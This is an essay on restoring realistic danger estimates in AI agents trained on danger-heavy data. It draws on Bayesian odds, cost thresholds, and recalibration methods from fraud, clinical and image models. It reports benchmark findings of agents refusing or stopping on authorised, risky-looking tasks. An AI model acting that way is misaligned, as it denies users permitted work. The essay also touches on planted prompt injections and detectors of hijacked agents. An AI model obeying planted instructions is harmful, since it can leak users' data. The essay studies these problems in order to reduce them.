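# Restoring realistic danger estimates in agents trained on danger-heavy data

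## How danger-heavy training changes an agent's estimate of danger

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as opening files, sending messages or calling other software. It looks at the result of each action, then acts again. A few of the situations an agent encounters are dangerous. For example, a web page may contain instructions planted by an attacker, or an offhand request to clear out a folder may lead the agent to delete records that nobody can restore. Such situations are rare in ordinary use, so an agent that learned only from ordinary use would see too few of them to learn much. Developers therefore enrich the training data, which means making dangerous situations far more frequent there than they are in use.

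As a side effect of enrichment, an agent can learn the base rate of danger in its training data along with the signs of danger. The base rate is how often danger occurs across all cases in a setting. An agent's danger prior is the base rate that its behavior implies. If that prior is far too high, the agent stops, refuses or asks for confirmation during safe work. Repeating the training on realistic data would be expensive and would bring back the shortage of dangerous examples, so developers have an interest in corrections they can apply afterwards.

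### Why the training data is so lopsided

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making agents safer by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for how it handled them. The training set holds 2,353 cases, of which 2,000 are harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign. In a harmful case, the user's goal, the tools or the likely course of events would break a safety policy or cause real damage. A sensitive case is a legitimate request in a field where a mistake could do harm. The benign cases, 5% of the set, are ordinary low-risk work included to preserve helpfulness and reduce over-refusal.

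The imbalance comes from the need to cover many kinds of harm and failure. Loye and colleagues sort harm into ten categories and list thirty ways an agent can go wrong, from ambiguous instructions to badly formed tool inputs. That gives 300 combinations, so 2,235 harmful and sensitive cases average only seven or eight per combination. An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task. If one real episode in 1,000 were dangerous, collecting 2,000 harmful cases from real use would take about two million episodes.

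The training lowered the average risk score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 52.7% to 15.9% over four safety benchmarks. Its accuracy on a test of correct tool calls also fell, from 83.7% to 79.5%. It is harder to tell whether the model became too cautious in everyday work, because the tool-call test contains little that looks risky. The ablations varied the reward but not the mix of training cases, so they do not show how much of the new caution came from the mix.

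Chat models provide better evidence on that point. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts and varied the harmful share from 10% to 90%. A larger harmful share made the model more resistant to attacks but also more likely to refuse. In early runs on harmful prompts alone, it came to refuse harmless requests too. When the same group instead trained on fixed example answers or ranked pairs of answers, the mix made little difference. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adding 100 benign samples to training on example answers did significantly reduce over-refusal. But that experiment compared some benign data with none, and this difference may matter more than a change in the harmful share between 10% and 90%. A danger-heavy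 mix can evidently make an agent more cautious, but the agent's danger prior doesn't necessarily equal the share of danger in its training set.

### From base rate to posterior

Suppose an agent handles a company's incoming mail, and an episode is dangerous if somebody has planted an instruction to make the agent leak data. One warning sign is a request to forward a file to an outside address, which appears in 50% of dangerous episodes and 5% of safe ones. The sign is ten times as likely in a dangerous episode as in a safe one, so its likelihood ratio is 10.

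Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 episodes, half of them dangerous. A sign of danger appears in 250 of the dangerous episodes and 25 of the safe ones, so 250 of the 275 episodes with the sign, or 91%, are dangerous. This is the posterior, the probability of danger given the evidence. Now suppose that 100 of 100,000 real episodes are dangerous. The sign appears in 50 dangerous episodes and 4,995 safe ones, so the posterior is 50 out of 5,045, or about 1%. The sign is as informative as before, but the posterior is lower because there are far more safe episodes in which the sign can appear by chance.

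The calculation is shorter in odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In training, the prior odds of danger are 1 to 1, and the sign raises them to 10 to 1. In use, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and the same sign raises them to 10 to 999. The sign multiplies the odds by 10 in both settings, and taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). With natural logarithms, the prior log-odds are 0 in training and −6.9 in use, and the sign adds 2.3 to each. The gap of 6.9 stays the same whatever the evidence is, so subtracting this constant from the agent's log-odds can in principle correct every estimate it makes.

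Base rates affect detectors of hijacked agents in the same way. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector they trained ranks a hijacked session above a safe one about 88% of the time. But if attackers hijack 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts are correct, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. These figures imply that an alert has a likelihood ratio of about 4, so about 80% of alerts would be correct on a test set that was half attacks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a pool in which 87% of the runs failed, and adds that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

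Few people know the realistic rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict another model's misconduct, assumes a rate of 8%, the share of user requests that are malicious. The paper describes this figure as only the closest available stand-in for how often models misbehave.

### What a mistake costs

Whether a 1% chance of danger justifies stopping depends on the price of the two possible mistakes. A false alarm is caution where there was no danger, and a miss is a lack of caution where there was some. If p is the posterior, stopping costs (1 − p) × C_false alarm on average and carrying on costs p × C_miss. The agent should stop when carrying on is the dearer choice, that is, when

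p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for any table of costs, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the simple form above, in which correct decisions cost nothing. Acting against the more likely possibility can be sensible, as in Elkan's example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

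If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for caution is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the agent should still be cautious at a posterior of 1%. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, and the agent should carry on. The decision changes at a ratio of roughly 100. The comparison should also include episodes without the warning sign, because its absence is mild evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53.

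| | Danger in half of episodes | Danger in 1 of 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior with the sign | 91% | 1% |
| Posterior without the sign | 34% | 0.05% |
| Miss costs 1,000 false alarms (threshold 0.1%) | Stop in every episode | Stop only if the sign appears |
| Miss costs 50 false alarms (threshold 2%) | Stop in every episode | Carry on in every episode |

The agent is useless if it uses the training base rate and an explicit threshold that weighs the harm of a miss against that of a needless stop, because it stops whatever it sees. If it uses the real base rate and treats a miss as more harmful, it still stops at every warning sign, and warning signs appear in about one safe episode in twenty. Realistic caution therefore need not mean less caution in a particular episode, so a developer who measures success by how many stops disappear will misjudge it.

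Another trap is that enrichment sometimes serves to account for a miss being much worse than a false alarm. Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, so in effect they act on whichever possibility is more likely, which is a threshold of 50%. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of safe examples by C_false alarm / C_miss makes such an algorithm account for the difference between the two errors. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and there are 999 safe episodes for each dangerous one, this leaves about one safe episode per dangerous one, as in the half-and-half training set of the running example. An agent with that training and a threshold of 50% makes the right decisions even though its probabilities are wrong, stopping when it sees the sign (91%) and carrying on when it does not (34%).

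Suppose the developer then corrects the base rate and leaves the threshold at 50%. When the agent sees the sign, it now estimates a 1% chance of danger and forwards the file, so the correction has removed the protection that the enrichment was meant to provide. To account for the costs again, the developer has to lower the threshold to 0.1%. Lowering the threshold without correcting the base rate would count the cost of a miss twice and produce the agent that always stops. Elkan recommended keeping probabilities and costs separate by learning from the data as given, then using both to compute the decision. This is hard to do when danger is so rare that the data contain almost none of it, but the two can still be separated after training.

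It rests on two conditions. First, the agent's probabilities must be calibrated, so that danger occurs in about 1% of the cases to which it assigns 1%. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a score that only ranks cases is not enough for a cost threshold. Second, only the base rate may change, which means that dangerous episodes must look the same in training as in use, and so must safe ones (this is usually called label shift). Agent training sets may not meet the second condition. A language model wrote the RUBAS cases, and Loye and colleagues warn that synthetic scenarios may not fully reflect deployed agents. Differences in the safe cases alone can matter. With attacks held at 2%, changing only the mix of safe sessions moved the share of correct alerts from Abbasi and colleagues' detector between 3.9% and 11.7%.

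### Telling a wrong prior from misread evidence

The prior affects decisions only when the evidence leaves danger uncertain. If the mail agent found a sign of danger with a likelihood ratio of one million, the posterior would be 99.9% even from a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and the agent would stop under either prior. With equally strong evidence of safety, it would continue under either prior. An inflated danger prior therefore causes harm when work is permitted but looks a little suspicious.

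Current agents often fail to complete authorised tasks that look risky. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on executable tasks, varying separately how risky each task looked and whether the agent had permission to do it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. Qwen3.8-27B scored 97.4% and 37.1% on the same two measures, and a variant labelled "Uncensored" scored 66.4% and 90.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that current safety mechanisms work largely like "a global caution control". *SEAM* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports that Claude Opus 5 stopped on 23.8% to 32.5% of the benign tasks.

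Either a danger prior that is too high or a threshold that is too low would produce this pattern. Neither benchmark shows that the training mix caused the caution, and the agent may instead be misreading the evidence, treating a harmless cue as if it had a large likelihood ratio. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this explanation for chat models. It attributes over-refusal to innocent components of harmful training requests, which the model learns to associate with refusal. The study compared 248 benign examples built around those components with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The small matched set gave the better balance of safety and helpfulness, and the large general one still left strong over-refusal. If the base rate had been the whole problem, the larger set should have worked much better than the small one. Correcting the prior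 will not fix an agent that has learned to treat harmless cues as signs of danger.

### Four corrections, and the difficulty with agents

When the error comes from the prior, a developer can correct the model's outputs by adding a constant to the log-odds, which replaces the training base rate with the real one. Builders of fraud and clinical risk models do this. The developer can instead leave the outputs alone and change the threshold at which the system takes the cautious action. A short final training stage on data in which danger is as rare as in use changes the model itself without repeating the whole training. The easiest option is to state the real base rate in the prompt and rely on the model to take it into account.

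These corrections are easiest to justify for a single classification, with one input, one score and one decision. The detectors of Abbasi and colleagues come close to this, since each scores the record of a finished session once. But an agent has to decide while the session is still running, and it often outputs only its next action, with no probability of danger to add a constant to.

Even when there is a probability to correct, the developer has to decide whether the base rate is per episode or per action. If one episode in 1,000 contains a single dangerous action and every episode lasts ten actions, the base rate is 1 in 1,000 per episode and 1 in 10,000 per action. The agent's belief that the episode is dangerous carries over from one action to the next, so the base rate should enter that belief only once, at the start. A correction that subtracts 6.9 from the log-odds again at every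 action would soon outweigh any evidence of danger.

The agent's choices cause further difficulty because they determine what evidence it gets. Yang and colleagues note that the facts that determine whether an action is allowed, such as who owns a file or where a message will go, may emerge only during execution. An agent that stops at the first doubtful sign never learns these facts. If it continues, it encounters situations that its more cautious version never saw in training, and that a constant calculated from the training base rate doesn't account for.

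## Fraud and clinical risk models trained on resampled data

Banks dealt with lopsided training data long before AI agents existed. A card-fraud model scores each transaction, and the bank then approves or refuses the payment. Fraud is so rare that a model can be right almost every time by treating every payment as legitimate. Builders therefore often resample the data, changing the proportion of fraudulent to legitimate examples before training. Clinical researchers do the same for models that predict rare diseases and deaths.

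Undersampling discards legitimate transactions at random until the two classes are about the same size. Random oversampling keeps all the data and duplicates the frauds. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique) creates synthetic frauds that resemble the recorded ones. Any of these methods can make a model overestimate the chance of fraud. But the model's outputs are easiest to correct in this setting, because the builder knows exactly how much the ratio of frauds to legitimate transactions changed.

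### Deriving the correction

The odds formula used for the mail agent, in which the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, is a form of Bayes' rule. It holds both in training and in use, and under label shift the likelihood ratio is the same number in both. Dividing the equation for use by the equation for training therefore cancels it:

odds in use = odds in training × (prior odds in use / prior odds in training)

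On the log-odds scale, this becomes

logit(p in use) = logit(p in training) + logit(base rate in use) − logit(base rate in training)

For the mail agent, the two base-rate terms together give the correction of −6.9 found earlier.

In 2001, Elkan proved an equivalent formula, written in probabilities instead of log-odds. He recognized that the correction requires only the ratio of the evidence's probabilities in the two classes, which can be calculated from the model's output. He also suggested that a builder who doesn't yet know the base rate can train on a balanced set and correct the probabilities later. However, the theorem concerns true probabilities. If the model's estimates are wrong for its training data, the error remains after the correction. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a procedure for adjusting a classifier's outputs to new base rates.

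### Card fraud

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive the version of the formula that suits undersampling. The builder keeps every fraud and keeps each legitimate transaction with probability b, whatever the transaction looks like. If p is the true probability of fraud in the full data and p_s the probability in the reduced data, Bayes' rule gives

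p_s = p / (p + b(1 − p))

and solving for p gives

p = b × p_s / (b × p_s − p_s + 1)

In log-odds, this means adding log b, which equals the difference between the two base-rate terms in the general formula. Random discarding also satisfies the label-shift condition, because the remaining legitimate transactions are a random sample of the original ones.

OpenML (2020), a public archive of datasets, hosts a well-known set of card payments that this research group helped to collect. It covers two days of September 2013 and contains 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, a base rate of 0.173%. If a bank keeps only 492 legitimate transactions, to match the number of frauds, the kept fraction b is 492 / 284,315, or 0.00173, and its natural logarithm is −6.36.

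| Output of the model trained on equal numbers | Corrected probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17% |
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 63% |

Counting confirms the 90% row. Of 100 transactions with that output in the balanced set, 90 are frauds and 10 are legitimate. Each legitimate transaction the bank kept stands for 578 in the full data, so the full data has about 5,780 legitimate transactions for those 90 frauds. The fraud rate is therefore 90 out of 5,870, or 1.5%.

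The example payoffs in Elkan's paper show how much this matters. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud is above 3.8%, and a $100 payment if it is above 15.5%. The threshold never falls below about 2%, however large the payment. If the bank took an output of 90% at face value, it would refuse every payment that received it, but after the correction it would approve them all.

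The bank could get the same decisions without touching the outputs by moving the threshold instead. A threshold of 3.8% on the corrected probability is the same as one of 95.8% on the raw output, and 15.5% corresponds to 99.1%. For a single decision, then, correcting the output and moving the threshold are two ways of doing the same arithmetic. The corrected probability is more convenient when costs vary from case to case, as they do here. (A fraud model's threshold is a number that the bank can simply reset, whereas a language model that refuses requests has no such setting unless its developers build one.)

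In the table, corrected probabilities of 15% and 63% come from raw outputs near the top of the scale that differ by less than one percentage point. A model trained on 984 transactions is unlikely to be that precise. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues stress that undersampling makes the estimates vary more from one training sample to another, because it discards data. The correction has no effect on that variation.

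### Checking the formula against clinical models

Clinical studies provide a good test because they often publish each model's calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to the model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. The intercept is 0 for a well-calibrated model and negative for a model that overestimates risk. If a builder balances the classes in the training data and the model fully learns the new base rate, the intercept should equal the log-odds of the real base rate.

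Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, estimated the probability that an ovarian tumour was malignant in 3,369 premenopausal patients, 20% of whom had malignant tumours. They trained logistic regression models on 2,695 patients, using age, tumour size and the number of small growths on the tumour, and tested them on the other 674. Training on the original data gave a calibration intercept of 0.06. The intercept was −1.50 after undersampling and −1.32 after SMOTE, both close to the −1.44 expected from balancing a training set with 19.2% malignancies.

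A larger set of results shows where the agreement fails. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, in several cases with help from the models' original authors. They changed only the class ratio in the training data, balancing it by undersampling, duplication or SMOTE, and left the test data unchanged. The table below compares some of their intercepts with the value expected from the base rate per case.

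| Outcome and base rate | Model | Expected | Undersampling | Duplication | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, 4.0% | XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, 4.6% | Gradient boosting | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| Coronary artery disease, 11.1% | Logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, 13.9% | Neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
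| Elevated ketones, 21.6% | Logistic regression | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |

After undersampling, the intercept is within a quarter of a unit of the expected value in all five rows, so the formula would have removed nearly all of the average error. For logistic regression, it would have worked about as well after duplication or SMOTE. It would have failed badly for gradient boosting (a method that combines hundreds of small decision trees, of which XGBoost is one form) on the intensive-care data. The gradient boosting model trained on SMOTE data needed a correction of only −0.36, but the formula would have applied −3.03. If the model's estimate of a patient's risk of death were 30%, the appropriate correction would lower it to about 23%, while the formula would lower it to 2%.

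Other results from the same study are harder to interpret. A logistic regression for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 without any resampling, so something besides the base rate was wrong with it. In a sepsis dataset, gradient boosting matched the expected value after SMOTE as well. That model used only the patient's age, sex and number of sepsis episodes, which may have been too little information to distinguish synthetic patients from real ones.

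### When the extra examples are invented

SMOTE produces a new example by interpolation. It starts from a real minority case, picks one of the five most similar minority cases and places a new point at random on the line between them. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, write the rule as

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

Interpolation creates a new case by blending two real ones, and real cases may never look like the blend. Andersen and colleagues warn that interpolating laboratory values can create physically impossible patients.

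In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested how this affects the correction. Liu trained two kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and gradient boosting, on five public datasets of 768 to 8,000 cases, with between 1.9 and 70 ordinary cases for every rare one. Liu repeated five-fold cross-validation with ten random seeds and resampled only the training part of each fold. The main measure was the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency across ten bands of predictions, weighted by the number of cases in each band.

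Gradient boosting trained on SMOTE data had an average calibration error of 0.090. Applying the base-rate formula did not change the average significantly (0.096), and on *adult*, a dataset of 8,000 people, the error rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Recalibrating on held-out real data cut the average to 0.026. According to Liu, the formula is exact only when resampling changes only how often each class occurs, and SMOTE also changes what the minority class looks like.

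That explanation is plausible, though Liu calls it a hypothesis, and the same results suggest another. Gradient boosting had a calibration error of 0.082 before any resampling, so correcting the base rate could not have removed most of the 0.090. Averaged over both kinds of model, SMOTE raised the error from 0.052 to only 0.061, duplicating real cases raised it to 0.064, and undersampling raised it to 0.186. If the models had fully learned a base rate of one half from the SMOTE data, their error should have been much closer to that of undersampling. It seems that they learned only part of the change and the formula then overcorrected. The intensive-care model fits this account, since its intercept was far smaller than expected even after plain duplication, which adds no synthetic cases. A flexible model can learn to recognise cases it has seen twenty times without raising its estimates much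 for new patients.

Liu's paper is often clearer about SMOTE than about undersampling. Liu credits Dal Pozzolo's group with finding that the formula repairs undersampled models, and did not retest it. On the most imbalanced dataset, with 34 positives among 2,417 cases, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a control model trained on a balanced sample of the same size did just as badly. But because the control sample was also balanced, the comparison can't separate the effect of too few cases from that of a wrong base rate. A model that predicted a 50% risk for every case would have a calibration error of about 0.49 on this data, so the wrong base rate alone could explain the result.

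For agents, how well the formula works depends on how the developer enriches the data. If the developer records real episodes and discards most of the safe ones at random, the formula has a sound basis. Invented danger scenarios are riskier than SMOTE examples, which lie between two real cases. A scenario that a language model writes from a description, as in RUBAS, isn't tied to real cases in this way. An agent may learn that danger is common in episodes that read like written scenarios, and behave quite differently in real work. Subtracting the full constant could then remove caution that the agent needs.

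Suppose the warning sign appears in 95% of the invented dangerous episodes, because the writer made each danger obvious, but in only 50% of real ones. It appears in 5% of safe episodes, whether invented or real. When the agent sees no sign, it applies a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, when the right value is 0.50/0.95, or 0.53. Even with the base rate corrected, the agent underestimates the odds of danger by a factor of ten.

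### Recalibrating on natural-frequency data

Instead of calculating the correction, a developer can estimate it from cases collected at their natural frequency. The simplest method fits a single number, a:

logit(recalibrated p) = a + logit(original p)

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used this form of recalibration in their simulations. Like the base-rate correction, it shifts every estimate by the same amount, but the data determine that amount, so it works even when the model's estimates reflect only part of the training base rate. Because the shift is uniform, it can't correct estimates that are too extreme or too moderate.

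Platt scaling adds a second number that stretches or compresses the scores. John Platt designed it in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores can be any real number, and it fits

logit(recalibrated p) = β₀ + β₁ × score

Many builders now use a model's probability as the score in Platt scaling. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove that this version can't correct a model that fits its undersampled data perfectly. On the log-odds scale, going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.4, and going from 89% to 99% is a step of 2.5. Platt scaling on raw probabilities treats the two steps as equal because each is ten percentage points. Using the log-odds of the output as the score fixes this. For a perfect model, the correct fit then has slope β₁ = 1 and intercept β₀ = log b, which is equivalent to the undersampling formula.

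However, some models push their estimates towards 50% in a pattern that happens to match the shape of Platt's curve, and for those, fitting the curve to the raw estimates is right even after undersampling. Since a builder rarely knows which errors a model makes, Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a smooth curve to the log-odds instead of a straight line.

Isotonic regression is even more flexible, because it fits a series of steps and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. It can correct almost any distortion that preserves the ranking, but the probability at each step is an observed frequency, so it needs enough cases at every level of the score. Below the lowest-scoring dangerous case, it assigns a probability of exactly 0. An agent that trusted this estimate would never be cautious there, however harmful a miss might be.

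The three methods therefore differ in how many dangerous cases they need. When danger is rare, the standard error of the intercept a is at best about one divided by the square root of the number of dangerous cases. With 10 cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly half to double the correct odds, and with 100 it extends about 20% in either direction. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 per episode, getting that many cases means collecting about 10,000 or 100,000 real episodes and finding out which were dangerous. Even 10 cases would be useful, because the mail agent's uncorrected odds were wrong by a factor of 999.

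Platt scaling needs more dangerous cases, since they also have to be spread over a range of scores to give a meaningful slope. If they all score near the top, the data provide little information about the rest of the scale. Isotonic regression needs the most. If thirty dangerous cases are spread evenly over ten steps, each step has three, and one case more or fewer changes its estimate by a third. For comparison, Phelps and colleagues' simulations used calibration sets of 100,000 and 1,000,000 cases. The smaller set would contain about 220 positive cases at the lowest base rate they considered, about 0.2%.

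In Liu's experiments, Platt scaling cut the average calibration error of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025. Models trained without resampling had an average error of 0.052. Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so these figures are not evidence about undersampled ones. The results also call for some caution on the dataset with 34 positive cases, where about eight were available for recalibration in each run. Platt scaling cut the error there to 0.004, but a model that gave every case the same 1.4% chance would also score close to 0. When danger is rare, low calibration error is easy to achieve and is of little use unless the model still separates dangerous cases from safe ones.

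Carriero and colleagues published less encouraging simulation results in 2025. According to a summary by Andersen and colleagues, the simulations compared several machine-learning methods with and without resampling, and models trained on the original data were always at least as well calibrated as those trained on resampled data. The resampled models systematically overestimated risk, and standard recalibration did not fully correct this.

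Recalibration can fall short partly because all three methods preserve the ranking of cases, or at most create ties, so they can't restore information that the model has lost. In Andersen and colleagues' diabetes data, SMOTE reduced the area under the ROC curve (AUC) of a system called AutoGluon from 0.84 to 0.73. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. After such a loss, recalibration can make the probabilities accurate on average, but the model will still be worse at identifying the patients who are ill.

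The recalibration data must also be real. Intharah and colleagues randomly sampled 300 published applications of SMOTE and estimate that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. The test set then contains synthetic cases and an artificial class frequency, so a model can look well calibrated on it but be badly wrong in use. A developer who holds back part of an enriched agent dataset for recalibration would make the same mistake.

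When real cases are available, it makes sense to compute the constant both from the formula and by fitting it to those cases. If the fitted intercept is close to the formula's, the model probably learned the training base rate as expected, and the formula is a reasonable guide. A large difference suggests that something else has changed, as it had for the intensive-care model, and the fitted value is then safer.

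### Whether the enrichment was worth it

Much of the apparent gain from resampling can be achieved by lowering the decision threshold instead. In the ovarian cancer study, the model trained on the original data, with a 50% threshold, caught only 31% of malignant tumours and cleared 96% of benign ones. Resampling raised the share of malignant tumours caught to around 70% and lowered the share of benign tumours cleared to around 75%. Lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the base rate per patient in the training data, gave the original model about the same balance without resampling. The derivation above explains this, because a 50% threshold after balancing and a threshold at the base rate before balancing are the same point on the log-odds scale.

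Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also found that the resampled models were harmful at thresholds chosen for clinical reasons. They measured net benefit, which counts correctly treated patients and subtracts unnecessary treatments, weighted by the harm the threshold implies. At thresholds of 30% and above, the resampled models had negative net benefit, so treating nobody would have been better than following them. This is the double counting described earlier.

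Resampling did not improve the ranking of patients either. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 combinations of training-set size, number of predictors and base rate, with 2,000 runs of each. In the scenarios with a base rate of 1% per patient, the models trained on the original data always had a median AUC at least as high as those trained on resampled data, and undersampling often lowered it. Across their ten real datasets, Andersen and colleagues found that AUC changed by −0.002 with duplication, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The one clear gain was on a set of 3.7 million blood-glucose measurements, where undersampling raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.88 to 0.91. In the same model, another measure of ranking that gives more weight to the rare class fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

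Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect more from undersampling. Balancing the classes spreads out the low probabilities, so two cases with slightly different risks end up further apart and are easier to rank correctly. But the smaller training set also makes the estimates noisier. Undersampling helps where the spreading outweighs the noise, mostly among cases with a low probability of belonging to the rare class. In a simulation with 5% positive cases, the ranking improved greatly for the 89% of test points where the theory favoured undersampling. That simulation used a simple estimator and only 1,000 training cases, whereas the clinical results come from real patients and stronger models, so they are a better guide to what a builder can expect from resampling existing data.

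A developer who enriches agent training often adds dangerous cases that would otherwise be missing, whereas a hospital that discards healthy patients gains no new sick ones. The closest parallel is *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (Weiss and Provost, 2003), which used decision trees on 26 datasets and varied the share of the rare class while keeping the size of the training set fixed. The natural share generally gave low error rates, but a balanced set did well at ranking examples. So if a developer can afford only a few thousand episodes, filling many of them with danger may produce an agent that is better at telling danger from safety. The clinical advice to train on the original data assumes that those data contain enough rare cases to learn from.

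Weiss and Provost also tested the correction on balanced training sets, comparing trees that used the raw class counts with trees that adjusted the counts for the resampling. The adjustment reduced the error rate by an average of 10.6% in relative terms across the datasets, and increased it in only one. Weiss and Provost warn that calculating the correction from the fraction of rare cases, rather than the ratio of rare to common cases, makes it too small. If the natural ratio is one to five and the training ratio is one to one, the correct factor is 5, but comparing the fractions, one sixth and one half, gives 3.

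In all of these studies, the researchers could count how often the rare class occurred before they resampled the data. A developer who commissioned 2,000 danger scenarios has no such count, and needs another source for the base rate of danger in deployment before applying the formula.

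## Image classifiers deployed where class frequencies are unknown

An app that identifies plants from photographs receives photos of a different mix of species in each region and season, and nobody can say in advance how common each species will be. Label shift describes this situation well because a given species looks much the same everywhere. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) compares ways of correcting a classifier when class frequencies are unknown, and includes plant identification as one of its examples.

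The correction used for fraud models requires the base rate where the model is deployed, which developers of image classifiers can estimate from new, unlabelled photographs. It also requires the base rate the model learned, which for a neural network can differ from the class frequencies in its training data. A developer whose agent was trained on danger-heavy data may not know either rate.

### Correcting many classes at once

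An image classifier gives each class y a score f_y(x), called a logit, for the image x. To turn the scores into probabilities, it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. If π_y is the base rate of class y per image in training and π′_y is its base rate in use, the correction is

corrected score = f_y(x) − log π_y + log π′_y

With two classes, the difference between the corrected scores is the log-odds formula of the previous section.

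Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, apply this to long-tailed data, in which a few classes supply most of the images and many classes have only a handful each. They want the classifier to do equally well on every class, which amounts to assuming that all classes are equally common in use. The term log π′_y is then the same for every class and drops out. Their rule picks the class with the highest value of

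f_y(x) − τ log π_y

where τ is a scaling factor. With τ = 1, a class that is 100 times rarer than another gets a head start of log 100, or 4.6.

The scaling factor τ corrects for poor calibration, which is common in neural networks. Suppose a network is overconfident, and its scores are twice as far apart as they should be. Halving the scores and then subtracting log π_y picks the same class as subtracting 2 log π_y from the original scores, so the right value is τ = 2. Menon and colleagues suggest choosing τ by measuring calibration on held-out data. Multiplying log π_y by τ gives the right top class but not the right probabilities, so a system that compares the probability of danger with a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is has to divide the scores by τ first and then subtract log π_y.

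Some earlier methods divided each class's score by a number that grew with the class's frequency. Menon and colleagues point out that if a rare class has a negative score and another class has a positive one, dividing by positive numbers can't rank the rare class first, but subtracting from the scores can.

The correction still requires calibrated probabilities, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses. It also requires label shift. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions whether this holds for rare classes, because a few training images don't cover the variety of later images. Enriched agent data can have the same problem even when danger is plentiful, if each kind of danger appears only a few times, as in RUBAS.

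### Estimating the base rate by repeated averaging

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the new base rates with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It needs the classifier's outputs on a batch of new cases, but no labels:

1. Take the training base rates as the first estimate.
2. Correct the output for every new case, using the current estimate as the base rate in use.
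3. Average the corrected outputs. The average is the new estimate. Return to step 2 until it stops changing.

The procedure works because correct probabilities, averaged over many cases, equal the base rate. If the average is below the current estimate of that rate, the estimate is too high.

After training on data in which half the episodes were dangerous, the mail agent estimates a 91% chance of danger when the warning sign is present and 34% when it is absent. If 10% of new episodes are dangerous, the sign appears in 95 of 1,000 episodes and the average estimate is 40%. Correcting the estimates to a base rate of 40% lowers their average to 32%, and correcting them again to 32% lowers it to 26%. The average keeps falling, by less each round, until it settles at 10%, which takes many rounds because a single sign is weak evidence.

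Saerens and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with base rates from 10% to 90%, and repeated the experiment ten times. When the true base rate was 10%, the average EM estimate was 14.7%. Correcting with the estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true base rate.

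The estimates at both ends of the range were too close to 50%, the class frequency in the training set. This error is tolerable at 10%, the lowest frequency the experiment tested, but danger in agent work may be a thousand times rarer.

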